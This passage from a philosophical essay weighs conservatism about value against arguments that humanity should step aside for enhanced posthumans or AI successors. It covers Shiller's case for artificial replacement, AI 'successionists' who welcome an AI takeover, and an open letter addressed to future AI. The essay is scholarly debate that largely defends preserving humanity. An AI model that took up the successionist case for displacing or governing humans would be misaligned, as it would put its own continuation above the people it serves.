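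Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's conservatism improves on the usual appeals to human nature. Critics of those appeals ask why features that evolution produced blindly should be specially valuable. Cohen doesn't have to claim that they are. On his view, if we had evolved differently, we would have the same reason to preserve that nature instead.

This suggests an answer to Finneron-Burns's question about bodies that doesn't rely on kinship. A conservative needn't show that bodies are better than machines, only that they are part of the valuable thing that exists. But wisdom teeth are part of it too, and people don't generally mind losing those. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a feature's importance depends on its role in a thing's sociocultural identity, which depends partly on its history. Eating together, dancing, sport, sex, childbirth and growing old run through almost everything people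 have made and written, so losing our bodies, unlike losing our wisdom teeth, would cut us off from much of human culture.

Even so, they deny that Cohen's view supports a general objection to enhancement. Some enhancements preserve what people already have. In one example, Edward takes drugs that give him thirty more years without physical or mental decline, which they compare with replacing the worn stonework of an old building. In another, Charles takes a drug to control his pathological envy because it is wrecking his marriage. He gives up one existing thing to save another he values much more. Cohen's luck egalitarianism may even require some enhancements, since nobody earns the talents they are born with.

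Other enhancements would change people without preserving anything in particular. Pugh and colleagues propose that such a change respects existing value if it is "organic", which means roughly that it keeps the thing's form and function continuous and doesn't rupture our sense of heritage. Speed is a poor guide to whether a change is organic. Electricians could wire All Souls in a week without threatening its identity, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be an intrusion even if it took decades to build. Average IQ scores rose through much of the twentieth century, and hardly anyone regards that as a loss. By contrast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined making every newborn child female, which might count as an enhancement because women live longer. Pugh and colleagues think this would be such a sharp break from human life so far that conservatives could object even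 if the outcome were better.

The test is too easy to pass because it refers to a sense of heritage. A government could teach children that the glass tower had always been there, and nobody would feel any break with the past. It would be better to ask whether people can still understand and use what earlier generations left them, whatever they feel about it.

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same three philosophers argue that opponents of an enhancement must show that it would break the continuity of our shared biological and cultural history, or our connections with other people. They doubt that longer lives would, since life expectancy has already risen dramatically without doing so. But a much larger increase could disrupt how culture is passed on in a way that past increases did not. A town of 75,000 people who live to 75 needs about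 1,000 births a year to maintain its population. If they lived to 1,000, it would need about 75. Schools would nearly vanish, most people would seldom meet a child, and hardly anyone would take over work from people who had died.

### Danaher's conservative case for enhancement

Danaher argues in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* that conservatives should want to prioritize developing enhancements. He says automation already threatens much of what they value, and enhanced people might be able to protect it. He imagines a surgeon who has spent years mastering her work. Her hospital then buys robots that are more precise and never tire. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses something central to her life. If the hospital had instead invested in drugs that steadied its surgeons' hands and reduced their fatigue, it might have improved results and kept the surgeons.

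Danaher sees the same threat in politics and private life. Officials increasingly rely on algorithms that few people can understand, which makes it harder for citizens to take part in or challenge decisions. He suggests that improving people's memory, concentration and education would help them keep up. In private life, a person achieves something only if the result depends in the right way on what she does, and that link weakens as machines do more for her.

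A conservative might prefer to resist both automation and enhancement. Danaher agrees that this would probably be ideal, but he thinks automation is too profitable, and already too much a part of everyday life, for people to stop it.

Danaher wants to maintain our current set of values, such as meaningful work and democratic participation, while Cohen wanted to keep particular valuable things. These aims could conflict if, for example, surgery survived as a human profession only because surgeons had changed so much that they had little in common with anyone alive now. This is a real possibility because the machines keep improving. Steadier hands might be enough to keep up with them for a few years, but surgeons would then need quicker perception, and after that a better memory, with no obvious place to stop.

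Danaher concedes that automation is advancing much faster than biomedical enhancement, but argues that the danger makes enhancement more urgent. That follows only if enhancement has some chance of catching up, and the gap has grown since he wrote. Rules that reserved some work for people would protect the surgeon's career without changing the surgeon. Danaher is right that such rules are hard to enforce, but conservatives have more reason to try them than he acknowledges.

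### A series of small changes

The surgeon's upgrades could continue over many generations. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) follows common usage in defining posthumans as beings so enhanced that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". The definition is vague, as any definition would have to be if people became posthuman in small enough steps.

Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the features that matter to humanity's identity and replaces the rest, with old and new features replaced at the same rate. After n generations, the share of our features that remains is 0.99ⁿ. Nobody could count such features, but the calculation illustrates how small changes build up.

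| Generations from now | Years, at 25 per generation | Share of our features remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 99% |
| 50 | 1,250 | 61% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 37% |
| 300 | 7,500 | 5% |
| 500 | 12,500 | 0.7% |

Parents and children always have nearly everything in common, so it is hard to believe that humanity could end between one generation and the next. But if it never does, humanity still exists after 500 generations, when almost nothing we would recognise is left.

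Evolution gives us a reason to reject this conclusion and to think that preservation requires more than an unbroken line. About 375 million years ago our ancestors were fish, and every step from them to us was small. If an unbroken line were enough, those fish would have been preserved in us, and in frogs as well. Someone who had cherished the fish for what they were would not think they had been preserved.

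Preservation more plausibly comes in degrees. Derek Parfit made a similar proposal about persons. He distinguished psychological connectedness, the direct links such as memories and intentions that can be stronger or weaker, from psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections. We can apply this distinction to humanity if we count two generations as strongly connected when they share at least half of the relevant features. The 50th generation shares 61% of these features with us, and the 100th shares 61% with the 50th, so each pair is strongly connected. But the 100th shares only 37% with us, so we are not strongly connected to it. Because the chain of strong connections is unbroken, humanity has been transformed rather than replaced, and the degree of connectedness measures how much of the original is left.

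Latin changed into Italian and French gradually, without any generation speaking a different language from its parents. But by 813 a church council at Tours was telling priests to preach in everyday Romance or Germanic speech, because congregations could no longer follow Latin. Something had been lost by then, though nobody could name the year. Etruscan died out when its speakers' descendants took up Latin, and it left no daughter languages. Someone who cherished both languages would have some reason to mourn Latin and more reason to mourn Etruscan.

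Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, asks whether the idea of posthumans presupposes a human essence. Conservatives don't need to assume one if preservation is a matter of degree. They can say that a later generation has kept less of humanity than an earlier one without naming any feature that every human must have.

Treating the loss as a matter of degree also means that people who have reason to refuse a change all at once have reason to refuse it in small steps. Suppose a complete transformation would make humanity better by 10 units, and the reason against losing humanity as it now is has a strength of 15. A generation that could make the whole change at once should refuse. Suppose instead that the change comes in 100 equal steps, each with a gain of 0.1. If the conservative reason applied only to the step at which humanity was finally lost, it would give people no reason to refuse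 any of the steps before it. If each step carries an equal share of the loss, 0.15, the loss outweighs the gain at every step, and people have reason to refuse each one.

In practice, some steps would involve more loss than others. A generation that gave up language would lose far more than one that gave up wisdom teeth, so the loss might be slight for centuries and then heavy within a few decades. Some steps would involve no loss, because they would add something without displacing anything worth cherishing, as the plumbing at All Souls probably did. The conservative would say that loss occurs wherever people stop handing on something central, which may happen at several points.

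Later generations might approve of every step, but that wouldn't show that they had kept what mattered. Davies discusses an example that the philosopher Nicholas Agar takes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people" without emotions replace human beings. The pod people are content, but Agar thinks it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, because emotions are valuable to us as humans. Davies replies that what counts is how much a value matters to the person, not whether it is typical of the species. A young radical could have reason to stop herself from becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalism is perfectly human. If Davies is right, we don't have a reason to pass on a trait just because it is human.

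Each generation in the series has different reasons under each version of conservatism that Nebel distinguishes. Under existential conservatism, people have reason to keep humanity as it is when they make their choice, so the 300th generation should protect its own form of humanity and has no reason to return to ours. Under attitudinal conservatism, people's reasons depend on what they love. Most of us know our family from our grandparents to our grandchildren, and over those five generations humanity would keep 96% of its features. Humanity could therefore change almost completely over the whole series without anyone losing much that they were attached to.

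Object-affecting conservatism might even favour the changes. A girl who grows up loses most of what she was like at three, but growing up is still good for her. If humanity has a good of its own, a long transformation could be good for it in the same way, but only if humanity is still the same thing at the end.

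## Whether equally good successors could make up for the loss of humanity

Most replacements people fear would involve killing or coercion, which would be wrong whether or not conservatism about value is true. The successor future involves neither and contains as much happiness, knowledge and art as the human future. Any objection to it has to rest on the loss of humanity itself.

The case against replacing individual people doesn't help much in deciding whether humanity could be replaced. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that creating one animal can make up for killing another if they are not self-conscious, but that persons aren't replaceable in this way. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, rejects much of Singer's case for the claim about persons. But even if Singer was right that no person is replaceable, humanity as a whole might still be. Every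 generation takes the place of an earlier one, and we don't normally think this wrongs anybody.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller argues that humanity should choose to be replaced. The argument of Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* has five premises and a conclusion:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we want, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
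2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst features, such as physical decline, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even when our choice changes which individuals come to exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if we used them to sustain artificial creatures rather than human beings.
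5. Humanity could come to an end in relative comfort.
6. So once we can create such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have the company of one another and of their artificial progeny. Nobody would stop people from having children. Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, but he leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to continue.

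Premise 3, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral claim. He defends it from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet for later generations. A policy that changes the climate also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who live on the hotter planet would not have existed without the policy. The wrong therefore can't be that it makes those particular people worse off. Shiller infers that the wrong is choosing a lower level of well-being for the future over a higher one. But if we have reason not to choose the lower level, we should also have reason to choose the higher one when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

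A conservative about value can grant premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, and can agree that we have reason to benefit future generations. But the conservative denies that the benefit is the only important consideration whenever the burden on us is small. Suppose a generation that didn't much care about cathedrals could demolish every medieval cathedral in Europe to build better housing for its grandchildren. The demolition would be only a small burden on that generation, but there would still be a reason against it. Premise 3 counts only benefits to future people and burdens on present ones, so it leaves out any reason that comes from the thing we would give up.

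Shiller suggests that a sceptic could take this line and hold that our value can't easily be replaced. He then asks what we have that artificial creatures would lack. The only obvious candidate he finds is naturalness, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. The conservative should decline to answer his question, because answering it would mean accepting that a reason to keep humanity has to come from some valuable feature that no successor could have. We don't think this about friends. Many other people may be as kind and witty as a friend, and we still have reason not to trade her for one of them.

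Premise 3 also requires a great improvement. The successor future is no improvement, so Shiller's argument gives us no reason to choose it. He would presumably regard the two futures as a tie, since he believes there is no weighty justification for wanting humans always to be around. Even a weak conservative reason would then break the tie in humanity's favor. This doesn't settle how much better successors would have to be to outweigh that reason.

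In a footnote, Shiller suggests a stronger thesis, which he finds about equally plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and devote the resources to artificial creatures. These creatures would avoid the desperate lives that wild animals often live. The conservative has the same kind of objection here, because whales and wolves are worth keeping too.

### Williams on loyalty to humanity

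Shiller thinks our reluctance comes from attachments like those that bias people towards their own race or sex. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends the attachment to humanity against this comparison. He argues that human beings matter to us, though there is no point of view of the universe from which they could matter or fail to matter. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we don't need to know anything more about them before we try to get them out.

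Critics call this speciesism, and object that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or moral character that helped keep the system going. People who favour human beings don't usually make any such further claim. Williams admits that this doesn't clear them of prejudice, because a critic can answer that the prejudice is so deep that nobody can even state a reason for it.

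He also replies that other animals can't ask us to justify what we do, so the only question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about his relations with people of colour would already be prejudiced. This reply works for cows but not for successors, who could ask us for reasons and offer their own.

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines such beings, benevolent aliens who have been more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, of some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate with them on principle, while others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to an ethical concept we already have, loyalty to one's species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to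 the Basques. He then supposes that the aliens, after careful study, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. The collaborators, who share the aliens' moral principles, might have to agree. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Williams's question "Which side are you on?" is hard to improve on as an answer to an invader. It is less helpful to people deciding peacefully whether humanity should have successors, because members of any group can ask it, including groups that deserve no loyalty. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university course notes, adds that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. If so, giving up the point of view of the universe doesn't favour either view, and we still need to know which group loyalties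 are acceptable.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against complaints of this kind from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how much favoring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the burning building case by supposing that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. Most people would feel much less urgency about rescuing them, which suggests that in the original case we were responding to the presence of persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning. If we had to choose between a permanently unconscious human and a friendly alien who was a person, Pugh and colleagues think we would have to save the alien.

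They are more sympathetic to partiality when a human person is in one room and an alien person in the other, and think choosing the human may be permissible. They doubt that belonging to the same species could justify this by itself, but suggest that a shared history might, since only other humans took part in developing the capacities that separate us from other animals. They think this reason is very weak, though, and applies only after we have met our duties to persons of every kind. They also accept that partiality for humanity may turn out to be a bias on a par with racism if nobody can find a better defence of it.

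### How a conservative reason differs from loyalty

The conservative reason for preserving humanity concerns whether a valuable kind continues. It isn't a reason to save a human before an alien, because neither kind would end with the death of one member. It is compatible with treating every person alike.

The conservative case for preserving humanity doesn't depend on our being human. Suppose intelligent machines have lived on Earth for 300,000 years, with their own languages, music and wars, and are now considering whether to die out and be replaced by newly designed human beings whose lives would be exactly as good. Someone loyal to humanity would welcome the replacement. A conservative about value would think there was reason for the machines to continue, even though the humans would be more like us. Anyone who agrees with the conservative here isn't merely favoring their own kind.

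The charge of racism can return in another form, however. Racists sometimes say that their race is a valuable existing thing that newcomers are replacing, and a principle that protects any existing valuable kind seems to support them. The conservative has to reply that a race isn't valuable for its own sake. A people's language, songs or way of life are the parts of its past worth preserving, and outsiders can learn them whatever their ancestry. Even when a culture is worth preserving, that gives nobody a right to shut people out or tell them whom to marry.

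I think this reply is correct, but it makes the case against successors harder to defend. If ancestry doesn't matter to the value of a culture, conservatives can't easily insist that only our biological descendants could carry on what is valuable about humanity. Successors who spoke our languages and wrote new music for our instruments would continue some of it. Conservatives can answer that human culture depends on human bodies in a way it doesn't depend on skin colour, so beings with no childhood or old age would be cut off from much of it. On this view, the size of the loss depends on how the successors live. Successors who grew up in families and grew old would preserve much more of humanity than a single vast mind would, even if both were made of silicon.

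### The debate about AI successors

People who work on artificial intelligence have recently debated in public whether AI should replace humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Researchers from several major AI companies attended. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to think about building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Samuel calls those who welcome such a handover AI successionists. They think it would be wrong to keep AI subordinate to humans if it became our moral superior, even if letting it take over meant we died out.

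Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it at present. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create forms of value we can't imagine. His podcast, The Trajectory, has featured others with similar views. One episode is about the British cosmologist Martin Rees's belief that we should step aside if our successors are conscious.

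Several well-known people in technology have said similar things. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that we shouldn't resist it, though the machines may displace us from existence. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us.

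Sutton's claim about inevitability doesn't bear on whether replacement would be a loss, since many inevitable things are losses. The images of the torch and the bootloader are more relevant because both give humanity only instrumental value. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do, and a torch is worth carrying until somebody offers us a brighter one. People who accept these images are therefore rejecting Frick's first premise. The images also resemble the view of value that Cohen objected to, on which a valuable thing is a vessel for something else that matters.

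A successionist can reply that if consciousness is as rare as Faggella suggests, keeping it in existence may matter far more than who has it. This is convincing when the alternative to successors is a universe with nobody in it. *Why I am not a successionist*, an online post, accepts that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. The post still rejects choosing successors over our actual descendants because the successors would be better, even if our descendants spread through space more slowly and produced less good in total. Conservatives about value can take the same position, since creating successors as insurance against extinction is compatible with trying to prevent it.

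One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would be content if no humans survived. He thought the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI had learned from human writing. Successors trained on our books would have a connection with the human past, but so would anyone who read those books. His remark gives us a reason to preserve the books, and perhaps to hope that successors read them, but it doesn't show that the writers' descendants are dispensable.

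In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers what AIs would have to be like before we could accept them as successors: whether they would be conscious, whether there would be many distinct individuals among them, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. These conditions are sensible, but they test whether the successors' future would be as good as ours. If AIs met all of them, the result would be the successor future, which is the case where conservatives and their opponents begin to disagree.

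Samuel's own objection to the successionists is that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to us. This is close to Williams's view and has the same limit, because the successors would be valuable to themselves. A conservative about value can make the more ambitious claim that the successors too would have reason to regret our disappearance.

### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

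The philosopher Émile Torres opposes replacement but thinks the new vocabulary hides much of the support for human extinction. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism while hoping for a future that our species wouldn't survive. They want to become posthuman themselves, by radically enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds, rather than have separately designed machines displace us. Torres regards both groups as pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue increasingly about which kind of extinction is best.

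Torres distinguishes between creating or becoming a posthuman species and letting that species replace ours. People who hold what Torres calls the coexistence view accept only the first step, while those who hold the replacement view accept both. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible in practice because posthumans who ran the world would find us useless and want the resources we used.

Conservatives about value should agree that the word "successionism" is too narrow, since a transformation can also lose most of what humanity now is. But a transformation and a replacement can differ in how much they preserve, and calling both "extinction" makes this harder to see. Torres also counts people as pro-extinctionist partly because of what would probably happen if they got what they wanted. Someone may sincerely hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side but misjudge how likely that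 is. Critics should call that person's plan reckless rather than say that the person welcomes the end of humanity.

### Hendrycks on what only humans contribute

In *Eigenism*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) proposes a theory on which a being could have reasons of its own to keep particular others in existence. He starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in survival comes in degrees. In this theory, an agent's identity is a pattern of information, such as memories, relationships and traits, and other beings can carry parts of it. The agent should care about each being's well-being in proportion to how much of the pattern that being carries. It should therefore maximise the sum of c × w over everyone, where c is a being's connectedness to the agent and w is its well-being.

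Egoism and utilitarianism are special cases of this formula. An egoist sets c at 1 for itself and 0 for everybody else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone, and would therefore let any being that produced slightly more well-being replace the utilitarian. Hendrycks wants something in between. He also thinks a being should get credit only for what it adds to what others already carry. If only a thousand copies of *Hamlet* were left, shredding 999 would lose nothing of the play, but shredding the last one would destroy it. Similarly, he describes an update that wipes an AI's memory and character as destruction followed by replacement.

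He hopes that AIs which share a long history with particular people will come to treat human flourishing as part of their own good. To see how far this protects us, suppose an AI's pattern consists of ten equally informative pieces, two of which only humans carry. For simplicity, treat humanity as a single carrier with a well-being of 100. Its connectedness to the AI is 2/10, so it contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20 to the sum. If humanity died out, the AI would lose those 20 units, and equally happy successors that carried neither piece could not make up for them.

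Now suppose the successors, also with a well-being of 100, learn both pieces before humanity dies out. While humanity and the successors both exist, they share the credit, so each has a connectedness of 0.1 and contributes 10. When humanity disappears, the successors' connectedness rises to 0.2 and they contribute 20, so the total doesn't change. By this calculation, humanity is irreplaceable only until somebody else has learned what it knows.

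A conservative about value would not accept that result. You don't lose a reason to want a friend to live when she has told you every story she remembers. Hendrycks's theory also gives each agent reasons that depend on its own pattern, as attitudinal conservatism gives people reasons that depend on their attachments. On Hendrycks's theory, an observer equally connected to everyone would therefore be indifferent between the two futures. The theory's advantage is practical, since an AI might come to care about people it had lived with even if it accepted no argument about final value.

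### When successors already exist

If humanity has a claim to be preserved because it is valuable and already exists, equally valuable successors will have the same claim once they exist. Suppose the conservative reason has a strength of 15 units for each kind, and only one kind can continue. Before the successors are created, there are 15 units in favor of humanity and none in favor of them, but afterwards there are 15 for each. A successionist could therefore remove humanity's advantage by creating the successors before the debate is settled. Once humanity was gone, conservatives would even have reason to defend the new arrangement against anyone who wanted to change it, so to a critic conservatism seems to favor whoever is already in place.

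Conservatives should admit that the order of events matters, as it does with the town's concert halls. The town may have good reason to keep a new hall once it is built, but that doesn't justify demolishing the old one. The people deciding whether to demolish the old hall still have a reason to keep it, even if they predict that this reason will lapse once they have ignored it.

The arrival of successors doesn't cancel the reason to continue humanity either. If humans make the successors, the two kinds will probably overlap for decades. During that time the last generation still has reason to bring up enough children for humanity to survive, and this conflicts with the successors' claim only if the world has no room for both. In that case, existential conservatism doesn't settle which should continue, though people who love humanity would still have reason to favour humanity because of their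 attachment to it. By then the successors would also have rights as individuals, so it would be wrong to kill them to make room.

The decision to create successors is therefore especially important. If people can foresee that a new kind of being would leave no room for humanity, their reason to preserve humanity is also a reason not to create that kind of being. The successionist can reply that the conservative is denying existence to billions of possible beings for the sake of humanity, which happens to have come first. But nobody suffers by never existing, and the successors' lives would be only as good as the human lives they replaced.

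### What the Neanderthals could have argued

Williams mentions that other hominid species have disappeared and that we probably contributed. The Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. If they had understood conservatism about value, they could have used it to argue for their own preservation, as we now do. If they had acted on that argument and kept us out for good, much of human history might never have happened. A critic can conclude that the argument always favours whoever is already there, and that we should be glad nobody followed it.

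Being glad of an outcome doesn't show that there was no reason to prevent it. Many people exist only because a war drove their grandparents to the same town. They can be happy to be alive and still believe there was overwhelming reason to prevent the war. Similarly, we can be glad that there are human beings in Europe and still think the Neanderthals had a good reason to want to survive.

The Neanderthal example also gives defenders of equal successors less support than it seems to. If our replacing the Neanderthals seems like an improvement, that is probably because we believe we have achieved far more than they would have. Conservatives have always accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to keep what exists. To make the example match a future with equally good successors, we must suppose that the Neanderthals would have gone on to have science, music and lives as good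 as ours. It is then much harder to feel sure that nothing was lost when they disappeared.

The critic could go further back, to the apes and early humans from which we descend. If each species had preserved itself exactly as it was, we would not be here. But most of that change was a transformation in which children were very much like their parents, and conservatives have less reason to object to that. Even the Neanderthals were not purely replaced, since most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. *Why I am not a successionist* considers the related challenge that anyone who approves of apes evolving into humans should approve of an accurate simulation that ran the same process much faster. Whether simulated descendants would continue humanity depends on what humanity is, so the speed of the change doesn't settle it.

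Conservatives should probably say that the best outcome 40,000 years ago would have been for both kinds of human to survive. The argument would then have given the Neanderthals a reason to protect themselves and given us a reason to leave them enough land, without preventing us from existing.

### Why both could not exist

Creating new beings doesn't conflict with the conservative reason so long as humanity continues. Suppose the Earth's resources could support 10 billion humans, 10 billion successors whose lives were equally good, or a mixture, such as 5 billion of each or 1 billion humans and 9 billion successors. All these populations contain the same number of equally good lives, so people who care only about the total have no objection to a mixture. Conservatives have reason to prefer any mixture in which humanity is secure to a population without humans. Replacing humanity here would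 therefore sacrifice something of value for no gain.

Anyone who favours replacement therefore has to explain why humans and their successors couldn't both exist. Shiller's explanation is that humans use resources inefficiently. Suppose each human uses as much as 10 successors, and the Earth could support 100 billion successors if there were no humans. Keeping 100 million humans would leave room for 99 billion successors, which is only 1% fewer. Even a fairly weak reason to preserve humanity might justify that reduction.

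Shiller comes close to accepting this. To the objection that humans should survive because they add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and giant pandas do, he answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. But he also says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, and that if preserving a species has any value, sustaining more than that is unlikely to matter. Frick agrees that the value of humanity doesn't require a large population. Their disagreement may only be about how many people are enough.

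A few thousand people could keep *Homo sapiens* alive, but they couldn't maintain several thousand languages, a film industry and modern physics. Frick gives a reason to preserve humanity in a flourishing state, and a reservation kept for the sake of diversity might not do that. A hundred million people could sustain much more. Conservatives would therefore want to preserve many more people than Shiller seems to have in mind, though this might still take only a small share of the world's resources.

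A successionist might answer that coexistence would not last. Torres, who opposes succession, makes the same prediction, because more capable beings would have little use for us and would want the resources we consumed. If this prediction is right, it is a reason not to create such beings, or to wait until we know how to share a world with them, but it does not show that replacement would be acceptable. It also raises doubt about whether successors who pushed us aside would be as good as we are, since they would be ignoring a reason to preserve us that they ought to recognise.

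*Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter to a future AI, written in the hope that it will end up in training data. It asks the AI to spare humanity for reasons that don't depend on taking the human side, and admits that the project is probably quixotic. But the conservative reason suits this purpose, because it would apply to an impartial AI just as it applies to us. Appeals to loyalty would persuade the AI only that humans have a reason to protect themselves.

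Living together might also require humans to change. Williams's aliens believe that too much self-assertion by one species makes societies unstable, so they would remove some of our peculiarities. Williams suggests that if two kinds were too different to share a life, the best they could do might be to make a non-aggression pact and live apart. That would satisfy the conservative quite well, provided there was enough room for both.

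The notes to the *Joscha Bach* episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, describe worthy successors as intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". Successors could do that while billions of humans went on living, so being succeeded in power is different from being replaced. Blue whales are worth preserving although they govern nothing, so a reason to preserve humanity isn't automatically a reason to keep it in charge. But Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character as well as its buildings, and people have always governed themselves, well or badly. If successors made every important decision and looked after us kindly, humanity would still exist, but it would have lost part of what made it worth preserving.

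## How much weight the reason to preserve humanity has

The strength of the conservative reason matters when successors would be better than us, when preventing extinction would be costly, or when future people would have bad lives. Cohen declined to say how much weight his principle has, and Frick also leaves open how strong his reason is.

Harry criticised Cohen for this and thought that most political philosophy is about weighing values against each other. Tom Hurka, commenting under Harry's post, was more sympathetic to Cohen. He suggested that philosophers may be no better than other people at exact comparisons, and perhaps worse, but may be good at working out the ways two values could compare. They can at least rule out a cake that is 99% sugar. Nobody can measure the conservative reason either, but we can ask what form it takes and how much weight it could plausibly have.

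### Fixed and proportional margins

Under the rule discussed earlier, we should keep an existing thing unless its replacement is better by more than a margin c. This margin could be a fixed number of units or a proportion of the existing thing's value. A commenter on *Against Conservatism About Value* similarly distinguished a fixed penalty for replacing people from one that depends on how much value they would have gone on to produce, and suggested that the two could be combined.

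The town's concert hall was worth 100 units and had a margin of 15. A fixed margin of 15 units and a proportional margin of 15% give the same result for the hall but very different results for humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that the human future is worth 1,000,000 units. The table also includes a fixed margin of 600,000 units, for anyone who thinks humanity deserves a much larger margin than a concert hall.

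| Successors' future | Gain | Fixed margin of 15 | Proportional margin of 15% (150,000) | Fixed margin of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% better | 50,000 | Replacement permitted | Keep humanity | Keep humanity |
| 50% better | 500,000 | Replacement permitted | Replacement permitted | Keep humanity |
| 100 times as good | 99,000,000 | Replacement permitted | Replacement permitted | Replacement permitted |

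A fixed margin of 15 gives humanity almost no protection, because successors only 0.002% better would exceed it. But a margin of 600,000 can't apply to everything, because the town would have to keep its old hall even if the new one were 6,000 times as valuable. Conservatives who want fixed margins therefore need different ones for different things.

Even a fixed margin for humanity alone would, strangely, make humanity easier to replace as its prospects improved. With a margin of 600,000 units, successors must be more than 60% better if the human future is worth 1,000,000 units, but only more than 6% better if it is worth 10,000,000. A margin proportional to the value of the human future avoids this.

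Neither kind of margin is likely to protect humanity from successors 100 times as good. A proportional margin would have to be at least 9,900%, and at that rate the town should keep its hall unless the new one would be worth more than 10,000 units. Most conservatives about value can accept that humanity would not be protected, since they already allow replacing a valuable thing when the improvement is large enough. Sass gives the example of a constitution, which may have final value because it expresses a nation's ideals, though the nation should still replace it if it no longer provides good government.

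### The number of future people

People who add up future lives have a different reason to prevent extinction, and it can be far stronger. Suppose a programme would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million but reduce the lifetime well-being of each of the 8 billion people now alive by 1%, a total loss equal to the well-being of 80 million lives. If humanity would otherwise have 10^16 future people, the estimate Greaves used, the programme would save 10 billion lives in expectation, or 125 times the loss. Someone who only adds up lives should support it even if it took all the well-being from everyone now alive.

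To compare this with the conservative reason, we have to invent a figure. Suppose the present generation should give up at most half its well-being, equivalent to 4 billion lives, to save humanity from certain extinction, leaving aside both the value of future lives and the harm extinction would do to people now alive. If the strength of the reason is proportional to the change in risk, a reduction of one in a million justifies a sacrifice equivalent to at most 4,000 lives, or about 20 minutes from each 80-year life. The programme takes nearly 10 months from each person, so it would have to lower the risk by at least 2 percentage points to justify that sacrifice.

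Uncertainty about the size of the future also affects the two reasons differently. If there would be only 10^12 future people, the programme would save a million lives in expectation, and people who add up lives should reject it. The conservative figure is 4,000 regardless of how many future people there would be.

The reason to preserve humanity doesn't need to grow with the number of people, because it concerns keeping one thing in existence, and humanity is still one thing when it has more members. A language that will have 100 million speakers isn't a thousand times more worth saving than one that will have 100,000. Handfield compares Cohen's conservatism to a constraint, which applies however long a thing has existed or will go on existing. Duration may still make some difference. A restorer has more reason to repair a fresco that will last another 500 years than one on a wall that will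 collapse next winter, but the strength of the reason need not be proportional to the number of years.

This creates a problem for the proportional margin. If the margin is 15% of all the good in the human future, it grows with every future life, and present people could have to sacrifice almost as much as they would if we added up lives. If it depends instead on how valuable humanity is as a particular thing, it can stay modest. But successors whose future was 5% better would then offer a gain equivalent to 5 × 10^14 lives, which would far exceed the margin. Conservatives seem to need a reason that is strong enough to rule out replacing humanity with slightly better successors without requiring ruinous sacrifices from the present generation.

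The most promising solution is to question the size of the gain, which is that large only if our reason to create good lives grows with the number of lives. On Nebel's view, we have no reason to create successors for their own sake. If we have no other strong reason to create them, a modest conservative reason could be enough to favour humanity.

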